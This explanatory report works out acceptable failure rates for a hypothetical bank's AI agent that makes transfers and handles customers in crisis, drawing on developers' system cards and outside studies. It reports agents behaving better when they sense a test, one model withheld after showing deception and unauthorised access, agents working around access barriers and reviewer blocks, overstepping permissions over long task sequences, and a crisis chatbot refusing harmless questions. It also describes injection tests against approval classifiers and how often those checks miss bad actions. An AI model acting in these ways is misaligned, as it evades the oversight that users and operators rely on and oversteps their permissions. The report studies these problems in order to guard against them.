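Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test and may behave better as a result. In the simulations, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original work, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task where any of the three models it compared showed such signs, GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports the comparison between the models but not the absolute rates, because a model may recognise a test without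 writing it down. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models get better at noticing them.

### Results without a pass mark

OpenAI doesn't publish a pass mark with its results by type of action. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says the model "meets our safety bar" for sexual content, although OpenAI expected violations to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI doesn't specify the bar, which is evidently above 0.07%.

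OpenAI publishes numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In one test of virology troubleshooting, the threshold for its "High" capability level is 31%, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 50.6%. A company that can set such thresholds could also set a limit on how often a model may make an unauthorised payment.

OpenAI has withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of an internal standard for agents' behaviour. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reports that the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. Begeek's *GPT-6.1 Astra ne respecte pas les standards de sécurité d'OpenAI* (2026) adds that tests had also shown deception and unauthorised access to outside services, and that OpenAI intends to fix these problems and reuse the underlying technology. OpenAI's decision applied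 to the whole model, whereas a bank with separate limits for different actions could have kept such a model for answering questions and blocked it from making transfers, provided the model could not reach the payment system by another route.

### Keeping safety out of the average

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, involve browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The other set came from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service, where agents issue refunds and change bookings. The study used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

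Each model did every task five times, which shows something that a success rate cannot. Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time. One always succeeds at four-fifths of the tasks and always fails at the rest, while the other succeeds in four out of five attempts at every task. If p is the success rate on one task, Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as

(2p − 1)²

and average it over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. A bank could find the tasks the first agent always fails and give them to staff, but it could not do this for the second agent, which may fail at anything. Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency was low even in recent models, and that reliability as a whole had improved only slightly over two years of rapid gains in accuracy.

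They also tested whether agents cope with faulty tools and reworded requests. Most handled technical faults well, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded. The bank's testers should therefore vary the wording of a transfer request as well as the payee and amount.

A run-time threshold works only if the agent is less confident when it is about to fail. Recent models have generally improved at this on the customer-service tasks, but not on the more open-ended GAIA tasks. The bank may therefore be able to use a model's confidence to decide when to stop a transfer, but these results do not justify relying on it in a crisis conversation.

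For safety, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model look for four kinds of violation in the airline tasks: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, failure to verify the customer's identity, and giving in to attempts to get around the rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models. Recent models broke the rules less often, and severe violations were rare. The safety score is

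1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations)

with severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time can still have a good average. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint instead.

The safety score is still an average within its own category. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. The weights also differ by no more than a factor of four, whereas the bank weights a failed crisis response 50,000 times as heavily as a bad answer. If the bank used the score's weights for the whole assistant, errors about fees would outweigh all its other errors.

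Twenty-six tasks are enough to find common errors but not to establish a low failure rate. Even if a model had completed all of them five times without a violation, it could still fail on 11% of similar tasks. The automatic judge may also have missed some violations, as judges did in *OpenAgentSafety*.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more an agent does without supervision, the more reliable it should have to be. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work, but it should not act alone. The bank could therefore accept a less reliable model for drafting transfers than for sending them.

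### When there is no safe way to do the task

Agents act unsafely much more often when they have no safe way to fulfil a request. *AURA-Eval* tested 20 models on 1,249 items. The most advanced models acted unsafely in 5 to 7% of cases when they could fulfil the request safely, and in 27 to 40% when the only safe option was to leave it unfulfilled.

Every task in OpenAI's workplace test had a safe solution, so Astra's 3.0% comes from the easier situation. Other results in the same card are closer to the harder situation. In one test, agents ran into a barrier they should have respected, such as an "access denied" error. OpenAI reports that Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these tasks were low-stakes, and the tests left out OpenAI's additional safeguards.

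Astra behaved better when a designated reviewer told it to stop. OpenAI's coding tool has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model can block a command and instruct the agent not to try anything similar. Astra never tried to get around such a block, while Sol did in 5% of runs. The bank's payment system should likewise return a message stating that it has refused the transfer and that the agent must not try another route, because an unexplained error might lead the agent to try again with a card payment.

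The bank also has to test cases in which the right outcome is no transfer, such as an invoice whose payee nobody can verify. Suppose the agent fails in 6% of cases with a safe solution and 33% of cases without one. Its overall failure rate is 8.7% if one test case in ten has no safe solution, and 19.5% if half have none. The bank could therefore halve its measured failure rate without improving the agent, by including fewer cases that have no safe solution.

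### Does safe text predict safe action?

OpenAI's results do not support the assumption that an agent that writes safe replies can also be trusted with tools, so they do not justify testing only the agent's replies to save the bank money.

In July 2025, ChatGPT agent gave safe replies more often than o3 in all 11 categories of a difficult set of conversations, but it was less safe in some of its actions than the version of Operator that ran on o3. It refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, while Operator refused 98%. When web pages tried to make it fetch and reveal private data, it resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for Operator. It was also slightly worse at protecting private data already in the conversation, though better at ignoring irrelevant instructions on web pages.

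Evidence from later models is mixed on whether replies and actions become safer together. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on conversations about self-harm but slightly worse at asking before transactions and preserving data. GPT-6 Astra improved on Sol in both replies and actions. Progress in one may suggest progress in the other, but a bank that relied on this connection would have missed ChatGPT agent's weaker refusals.

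The tests also differ in what testers must check. An agent asked to make a transfer may give a safe reply, saying that it needs approval, while submitting a payment order without that condition. A tester who read only the reply would pass the agent, so the bank's testers have to check the payment system's records as well as the conversation.

The same evidence is a reason not to use tests of money transfers to approve how an agent responds to customers in crisis. A model can ask before every payment and still miss a customer's hint that she is suicidal. Conversations about self-harm need their own assessment, and some of the system cards score them separately.

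### Is the type of action the wrong unit?

Some critics object that limits based on the type of action are too crude, because the same command can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. For example, an agent can safely save a file it created a minute ago, but if the user has edited the file since, saving overwrites those edits. OpenAI's data test covers this problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed it 17% of the time. At the bank, a €900 payment to a customer's landlord is routine on the first of the month, but the same payment the next day may be a duplicate.

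In one test of OpenAI's dots, something changed halfway through each task, such as the user's permission or the scope of the work. Dots, launched in September 2026, are agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and work for long periods across email, chat and other software. OpenAI reports that they behaved correctly in 45 of 49 tasks, including all 17 in which permission explicitly changed. The four failures involved partly ambiguous boundaries. Seventeen successes in 17 tasks are still consistent with a 16% failure rate, so the bank's payment system should check permission again when the money moves.

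A second objection is that harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. Reading a customer's file and sending an email are routine, but an agent that does both may send private data to a stranger. ChatGPT agent resisted attacks of this kind less often than others. It ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages in 95% of tests, protected private data already in the conversation in 78%, and resisted attempts to make it fetch private data and then leak it in 67%. The tests used different cases, so the number of steps may not explain the whole difference.

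Long sequences of tasks cause similar problems. OpenAI gave dots a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a last task. The agent's permissions often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and it had to infer the changes from records and earlier decisions. The agent exceeded its permissions in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. These violations were moderate, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, and OpenAI found no severe ones.

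Even if every task carried the same independent risk, going from 7 tasks in total to 12 would raise the violation rate from 8.6% to about 14%. The observed 19.7% suggests that the risk per task also grew, though nobody can rule out chance without knowing how many runs there were. A test of single transfers would miss this effect. The bank could reduce it by starting a fresh context more often, but this would again discard earlier remarks.

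### Limits by effect, state and sequence

These objections show that commands are a poor basis for limits, but they do not justify one limit for the whole agent. The bank can classify an action by what it changes and for whom, and take into account the state in which it happens and the steps that led to it. OpenAI's September test already counts effects. It treats a transaction as a failure only if it is unauthorised, and it counts a data leak regardless of which commands caused it.

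Suppose the agent orders a €900 payment. The effect is that a customer loses €900 to another person unless the bank can get it back. The state includes her balance, the payee's history and whether she has already paid the bill. The sequence includes an invoice the agent read two minutes earlier and four other payments it has made today. A gate could let the payment through if the payee is on her saved list and there has been no similar payment this month, and otherwise ask her first.

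Testing every combination separately would take many more tests. If the bank sorted transfers by three sizes, by whether the payee was new or known, and by whether the customer had recently changed her contact details, it would have 12 classes. To show a failure rate below 1 in 5,000 in each class, it would need 180,000 tests without a failure instead of 15,000. Data on the rare classes would accumulate slowly in real use. If 1% of transfers were large payments to new payees after a change of details, the bank would make 5,000 of these a year and need three years to collect 15,000.

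Sequences of actions are even harder to cover. Testers could not measure a failure rate for each one, because an agent with ten tools has 100,000 possible five-step sequences, even before counting differences in payees, amounts and messages.

The bank can avoid most of this burden by basing its release limits on action type and its gates on state and sequence. It would keep one tolerable failure rate for transfers and count every wrong payment against that rate, however the agent made the payment. Fixed rules could then handle the dangerous combinations. One rule could require the agent to ask before making a second payment of the same amount to the same payee within a month, and another could block messages to outside addresses after the agent has read confidential data.

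If the rule on repeated payments stopped 1% of transfers, the agent would ask 5,000 extra questions a year, which would cost €5,000 at €1 each. The rule would save money if it prevented more than five wrong transfers a year. It would also need reliable records of earlier payments. Enforcing a rule about confidential data would require tracking information from one step to the next, even if the agent paraphrased it.

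OpenAI's test of Auto-review for dots suggests a way to check such gates. OpenAI took records of real tasks and changed a detail to make one action impermissible, for example by deleting the sentence in which the user had allowed it. It created 30 such cases for each of six kinds of problem. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often the reviewer blocked something. OpenAI found the reviewer was slightly weaker when it was unclear whether the user had given permission.

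The bank could do the same with past transfers by adding an earlier payment, changing the payee's account number or removing the customer's approval. If the gate caught all 30 altered transfers in a test, the bank could be 95% confident that the gate misses fewer than one in ten such cases. That would be just enough in the earlier example, where the model gets 1,000 transfers a year wrong and the bank can allow 100. But the result would apply to the model's real mistakes only if the altered transfers resembled them.

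When a customer is in crisis, the sequence of messages may matter more than the wording of any one of them. For example, a customer might move all her savings to her sister and add that she won't be needing the money. The bank would need a model, rather than a fixed rule, to assess the whole conversation, and would have to test it on conversations in which no single message reveals the crisis.

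## Tests of responses to people in crisis

Testers can check a transfer against a payment record, but someone has to read and judge an agent's conversation with a suicidal customer, because the harm comes from what the agent says or fails to say about something the customer has just revealed. Qualified judges often disagree. Clinicians dispute, for example, whether suggesting less harmful substitutes for self-harm helps. Anthropic says that a user's intentions are often ambiguous, because the same question can come from a novelist, a researcher or someone in danger. The agent also gets no signal that a conversation has become a crisis.

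### OpenAI's tests of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can change the estimates considerably. The bank's invented figure of about one crisis conversation per 1,000 uses is of the same order of magnitude.

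OpenAI published these estimates along with an update to GPT-5, which was then ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 clinicians contributed, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the models' replies. The clinicians found that the updated model gave 52% fewer undesired replies than the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, based on 630 replies.

OpenAI also used automatic graders on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI estimates that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a separate set of long conversations, which it had found especially hard for its models.

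OpenAI chose cases that were likely to produce bad replies, because a test that every model passes can't measure progress. A score of 91% therefore does not mean that the model mishandles 9% of such conversations in real use. The score also depends on which hard cases the testers choose. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for the same update on two other sets. Acceptable replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on the set about self-harm intent, and from 80.5% to 89.0% on the set about self-harm instructions. If the bank applied the 9% to its 10,000 crisis conversations, it would predict 900 failures a year, but it would have no reason to believe that number.

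The change between versions is more informative. Failures on the hard conversations fell by about three-fifths, and OpenAI estimates that they fell by 65% in real use. It does not give the rate in real use before or after the update, so the bank can't work out a failure rate from this either.

### How far clinicians agree

OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71 to 77% of cases. Suppose that every reply has one correct verdict and that each clinician independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two clinicians agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

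(1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 71 to 77% then puts e between about 18% and 13%. If one clinician graded each reply, an agent that handled every conversation perfectly would still appear to fail in at least 13% of them. With e at 15%, a majority vote of three clinicians would be wrong about 6% of the time, which is 600 times Rule B's limit of 1 in 10,000. The actual error rate may be higher, because adding more voters won't resolve disagreements between clinicians who have different views of good care.

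The bank can get raters to agree more often by asking narrower questions. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), two psychologists checked whether conversations contained any risk of suicide or self-harm and, if so, whether the chatbot had offered crisis resources, such as a helpline. They agreed in 332 of 343 cases (97%). A strict limit is therefore more workable for a narrow requirement, such as giving a helpline number to anyone who mentions suicidal thoughts. This doesn't cover the quality of the reply, so the bank also needs clinicians' broader judgement, at least to compare one version of the agent with the next.

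### Developers' scores in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports two kinds of test on suicide and self-harm. In the first, the model receives a single risky message and passes if its reply doesn't help the user come to harm. In the second, another AI model plays a user, following a brief from Anthropic's policy experts, and the tested model has to respond appropriately throughout the conversation. Anthropic runs both tests on the model alone, as other companies would rent it, and in its own app, where a system prompt gives the model standing instructions.

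| Model | Single message, model alone | Single message, in the app | Conversation, model alone | Conversation, in the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 100% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.28% | 100% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 99.82% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 99.91% | 58% (±14) | 100% |

All four models responded almost perfectly to single messages, but in whole conversations the models on their own responded appropriately only 58 to 69% of the time. A bank using one of them would miss this difference if it tested only single messages. It starts from the lower rate and has to write its own instructions, which Anthropic encourages developers to do.

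The conversation tests are also small, probably about 50 conversations given the margin of ±14 points. If Fable 5's 100% comes from a similar number, its failure rate on such conversations could still be as high as 6%.

Anthropic's experts found that Fable 5.1 sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, and sometimes endorsed a user's fears about seeking help. All of these replies also discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support. An automatic check for a helpline number would have passed them. Anthropic changed the app's instructions before launch, which partly solved the problem.

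Newer models do not always respond better to people in crisis. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 had got worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that new app instructions largely corrected this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5, although Opus 5.5 is more capable at coding and professional work.

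The agent may also have to change course partway through a conversation, for example when it detects a customer's distress after answering briskly for five messages. Anthropic tested this by having newer models continue real conversations from the middle. Users had shared these conversations, some of which older models had handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, responded appropriately in 91% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 73% and the older Opus 4.1 in 36%.

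OpenAI now tests conversations in which no single message reveals the danger, and reports significant gains for GPT-6 Astra. It also tests the model with a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from separate conversations. The safeguard could help the bank if a customer cancelled her savings plan on Monday and sent all her money to her sister on Friday. To use it, the bank would have to keep records of its customers' distress, which many of them would not expect.

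### Independent tests and real conversations

In August 2026, the research group Transluce published a test of 77 variants of AI models from eight developers. The test simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 157 invented users, many of them difficult cases, who showed signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automatic judges looked for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real use to make the conversations more realistic.

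Transluce found that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they referred users to human support more often than older models did. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. For example, recent models still helped with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide, and in a few cases they helped with farewell notes. This is a particular concern for an agent that carries out requests, because it might also treat a suicidal customer's request to move all her savings to her sister as a practical task.

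Transluce did not find consumer apps generally safer than the same developers' models accessed directly, apart from the apps' banners with crisis resources. Anthropic's scores, however, show a large improvement in its app. The two evaluations used different conversations and graders, so both findings may be right, and the bank can't assume that either applies to its own instructions.

Stamatis and colleagues studied real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. Ash has two safeguards. Its chat model is trained to respond to signs of risk, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources.

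A language model read 20,000 conversations four times each and flagged 800 as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. The classifier had caught 456 of these. Psychologists reviewed the other 344 and found 80 that contained a risk. In 77 of the 80, the chat model had offered crisis resources without the classifier's help. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent, and in one of them the only sign was the letters "SH" in the user's last message.

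If all 456 of the classifier's alarms were genuine, it missed 80 of 536 cases (15%), while the two safeguards together missed three (0.6%). The second safeguard therefore caught 77 of the 80 cases the classifier missed, but 0.6% is still 56 times Rule B's limit. The true rate could be higher, because the psychologists reviewed only conversations that the language model had flagged.

The same paper shows how much a score depends on the test. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 ten prompts about self-harm and suicide 100 times each, 29% of its replies were harmful. In another published test, on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, all 2,000 of the model's replies were safe.

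### When the agent takes a crisis for ordinary chat

Suppose the agent mistakes 5% of crisis conversations for ordinary chat, and 20% of those go badly. Then at least 1% of all crisis conversations fail (0.05 × 0.20). At the bank, 500 customers in crisis would get an ordinary reply and 100 of those conversations would go badly, but Rule B allows only one failure a year. A stricter limit on the crisis path would not help these customers, because their conversations never reach that path.

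If m is the share of crises the agent misses, b the share of missed crises that go badly and f the failure rate on the crisis path itself, the overall failure rate is

m × b + (1 − m) × f

Even if f is zero, m × b must be at most 1 in 10,000. If b stays at 20%, the agent can miss at most one crisis in 2,000. If it still misses 5% of crises, at most one in 500 of the missed conversations can go badly. The bank could also reduce both m and b to 1%. Each option cuts m × b a hundredfold, but the bank may find it easier to improve both rates moderately than to make one almost perfect.

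The two numbers are linked because a detector mostly misses crises with faint signs, which the model is also likely to handle worst. A better detector may therefore miss fewer crises, but b may be higher for the ones it still misses.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector flags 99% of people who show signs of suicidal planning or intent and clears 99% of those who don't. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show such signs in a given week, so a million users in one week would include 1,500 people with such signs and 998,500 without.

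| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 people with signs | 1,485 | 15 |
| 998,500 people without signs | 9,985 | 988,515 |

Only 1,485 of the 11,470 alarms (13%) are real. The detector wrongly flags just 1% of people without signs, but they outnumber people with signs 666 to 1. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.15% of people without signs.

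Checking each message separately makes the problem of false alarms worse. With signs of crisis in 0.05% of messages, about 95% of alarms would be false. If errors on different messages were independent, a customer who sent 100 harmless messages would have a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and accepts some false alarms to find more real cases.

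At the bank, the same detector would catch 9,900 crisis conversations a year and raise 100,000 false alarms.

### Comparing the remedies

The bank could lower the detector's alarm threshold. Suppose the detector then catches 99.9% of crises instead of 99%, but flags 5% of ordinary answers instead of 1%. It misses 10 crises a year instead of 100, and raises 500,000 false alarms instead of 100,000. If 20% of missed crises go badly, the change prevents 18 failures, worth €1,800,000 at the assumed €100,000 each. That is €4.50 for each of the 400,000 extra false alarms, so the lower threshold is worthwhile only if a false alarm costs less than €4.50.

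The cost of a false alarm depends on what the agent does next. A small banner with a helpline number, like the one in Anthropic's app, costs little. If each false alarm cost €50, as assumed earlier, the extra cost would be €20 million a year.

Sending flagged conversations to a safer model is another response that does little harm when the flag is wrong. OpenAI does this with sensitive conversations that begin with other models. A customer who only wanted to know about a fee would still get an answer, though perhaps a slower one, so the bank could set a low threshold. The safer model needs the earlier messages too, or it may miss what triggered the flag. Switching models doesn't help when the detector misses a crisis.

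Those need a minimum standard for all chat, which reduces b. The ordinary model would not have to be as accurate about fees as the crisis path is about suicide, but it would have to respond safely if a customer's distress became clear, even if no alarm had gone off. Ash's chat model did this in 77 of the 80 cases its classifier missed. Because the standard applies to every conversation, the bank must ensure that it doesn't make the agent overcautious. Anthropic's app shows that this is possible, as Fable 5.1 refused only 0.45% of harmless messages about suicide and self-harm. Ash's model was far more cautious and directly answered only about 5% of questions that clinicians had rated very low in risk, such as which American state has the highest suicide rate. Three versions of GPT-5 answered all of them.

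A trained person may handle a crisis better than any model, but handing a conversation to one is the most expensive response to a false alarm because it takes staff time. If the bank handed over all 109,900 flagged conversations and each took ten minutes, the work would occupy 11 full-time staff, and nine in ten of the customers would not be in crisis.

A second check before the handover would reduce the number of false alarms that reach staff. Ash's classifier has a first stage designed to catch as many cases as possible, followed by a slower language model that confirms them. If the bank's second check removed 95% of the false alarms and 1% of the real ones, staff would receive 5,000 false alarms and 9,801 real crises. The number of crises that never reached a person would rise from 100 to 199, so the bank should still show a helpline number to customers whose alarm the second check dismissed.

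The remedies work best together. The bank could set a low threshold for the banner and the safer model, set a higher one for handover, and hold all chat to the minimum standard.

### When people stop confiding

False alarms can also make people less willing to talk. If a customer mentions that debt is keeping her awake and the agent asks about suicide, she may say less next time. Someone who has suicidal thoughts may fear that the bank will call the police, record the conversation or restrict her account.

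Even a small effect of this kind could cancel out the benefit of a lower threshold. In the example above, the lower threshold catches 90 more crises a year. If the additional alarms lead 1% of the 10,000 customers in crisis to hide how they feel, the bank loses the chance to help 100 people. Its statistics would still improve, because it wouldn't count the hidden crises as missed.

The bank therefore has to tell customers what happens after an alarm. In 2025, OpenAI said that staff reviewed conversations in which users planned to harm others and could refer an imminent threat to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That policy may encourage people to speak openly, but nobody sends help to a user who is in immediate danger and won't call a helpline.

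### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is one of the first laws on how chatbots must deal with suicidal users. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have and publish a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

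A similar New York law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts. It does not specify how many missed crises are acceptable.

Both laws exclude chatbots that companies use only for customer service, so they probably would not cover the bank's assistant. This is a weakness of defining the duty by type of product. A customer may mention suicide to a banking app not designed for companionship because it is open when she sees her balance.

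From July 2027, operators under SB 243 must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number includes false referrals but not missed crises. An operator with 9,900 correct referrals and 100,000 false ones would report 109,900 to the state whether it had missed ten people in crisis or a thousand.

Neither law sets a maximum failure rate, and no clinical body appears to have set one. Clinicians have helped OpenAI and Transluce define good and bad replies, but deciding how many bad replies to tolerate is a different task. A professional body might reasonably hesitate to publish such a number, because people could read it as an acceptable number of deaths.

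## Evidence from deployed agents: approvals, automatic checks and incidents

The usual safeguard for a high-stakes action is to ask a person first. Wealthsimple's customers have to submit every transaction themselves, and in laboratory tests recent models ask before nearly every payment. But asking prevents a mistake only if the person notices it, and data from programmers who use AI agents suggest that people often miss mistakes.

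### How often people say no

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it normally asked the user before doing either. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* blames approval fatigue, in which people who are repeatedly asked for approval stop paying attention to what they approve. The 97% approval rate does not prove this, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.5%. The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't measure how many dangerous plans users catch, because users may also reject a plan when they prefer another approach.

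A better sign of fatigue is how many users avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### A test with planted commands

Anthropic also measured how many dangerous commands people catch. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command didn't run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, an automatic check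 that decides in the user's place.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
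| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. The commands that got past the classifier were therefore also harder for people to spot, even though a person and a classifier are very different kinds of check.

In an earlier example, the bank's model alone gets 1,000 transfers a year wrong, and Rule B allows 100. If customers caught errors at the testers' rate, they would let 864 through. Auto mode, at its own rate, would let 110 through. If the bank used both checks and assumed that they miss errors independently, it would expect 95 wrong transfers and conclude that it met the limit. With the overlap in the study, 104 would get through, which exceeds the limit.

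### How far to trust the study

With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points, but it may not apply elsewhere. Anthropic sells the product that did better and gains if customers let its agents work without interruption. The choice of commands may also have favored the classifier, if whoever chose them had its list of forbidden actions in mind.

The testers had none of their own code at stake and were paid to complete a task. Each saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people become more careful after being caught out once. The decline from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret than the overall rate, because people who reached 50 requests may have worked differently from the start, for example by approving faster.

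Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a live database. It found harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

These users chose their own settings, however, and some choose manual approval for their most dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who does this when he changes live systems. Manual sessions may therefore contain more serious harm partly because the work in them is riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are not failure rates for ordinary use.

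Two outside organisations tested auto mode at Anthropic's request, but neither tested people. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Repeating the scenarios adds little evidence, and 72 scenarios without a successful attack can show only that the success rate on such scenarios is below about 4%. The attacks also succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode contributed.

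### What this implies for a transfer

A bank customer has more reason to check than the testers did, because the money is hers, and a name and an amount are easier to read than a computer command. She also confirms a few transfers a month rather than 50 requests in one sitting, so the testers' early rate of 17% is a fairer comparison than their late rate.

The customer's task is harder in other ways. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but a payment to the wrong Sarah looks almost identical to a payment to the right one. Wrong transfers are also rare. If the model gets one in 500 wrong, a customer who makes two transfers a month will see a mistake about once every 20 years, after confirming hundreds of correct ones.

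The study therefore gives no catch rate for bank customers, but it does show that the bank can't assume a high one. If a confirmation screen were the only gate, it would have to stop 90% of the model's errors to meet Rule B. In the study, professionals who knew they were being evaluated stopped 13.6% of errors, even though the errors were fairly obvious.

The bank could run a similar test itself. It could recruit volunteers, change the payee on one confirmation screen for each of them, and have the payment system refuse that order even if the volunteer approved it. The changes should match mistakes the model really makes. If 300 volunteers each saw one wrong order and half noticed, the bank would know the catch rate to within about six percentage points.

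### How auto mode sorts actions

Auto mode doesn't check file reads, because they can't change anything. Edits to files inside the user's project can do damage, but they also skip the check because programmers keep earlier versions and can undo the changes. The classifier checks most other actions.

| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files, making plans | Goes ahead |
| Editing files inside the project | Goes ahead |
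| Running commands, opening web pages, using other software, changing files elsewhere | The classifier decides |
| Sending code or passwords to an outside destination | Designed never to be approved |

Users can add rules that allow specific commands without a check, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow almost anything. To carry out a forbidden action, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Companies can add actions to the forbidden list.

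The third row depends on context. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and judges whether the user authorised this particular action. It doesn't see the agent's own explanations, so they cannot sway it towards a bad decision. It also doesn't see what the agent has read, so if the agent tries to delete a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. A gate of this design at the bank would be unable to determine whether an account number came from the customer's saved list or from an invoice.

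When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar design. Few actions reach its classifier, which blocks about 4% of them, and the user is never asked about many of those blocks. Cursor's developers also run the same case several times. If the classifier allows it six times and blocks it four, they usually find that the rule was too vague.

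### False alarms and misses

The classifier has a fast first stage that errs on the side of blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
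| Overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more bad actions through. That is sensible for coding, where a false alarm usually means the agent has to try once more, but it might be wrong for transfers. Suppose the bank had a gate with these error rates, asked the customer about every blocked transfer and always got the right answer. With 1,000 wrong transfers among 500,000, the first stage alone would miss 66 and raise about 42,400 false alarms. Both stages together would miss 170 and raise about 2,000. The second stage would save roughly €40,000 in questions at €1 each, but the 104 additional wrong transfers would cost €104,000. The bank should use the first stage alone, which would also keep it within Rule B's limit of 100.

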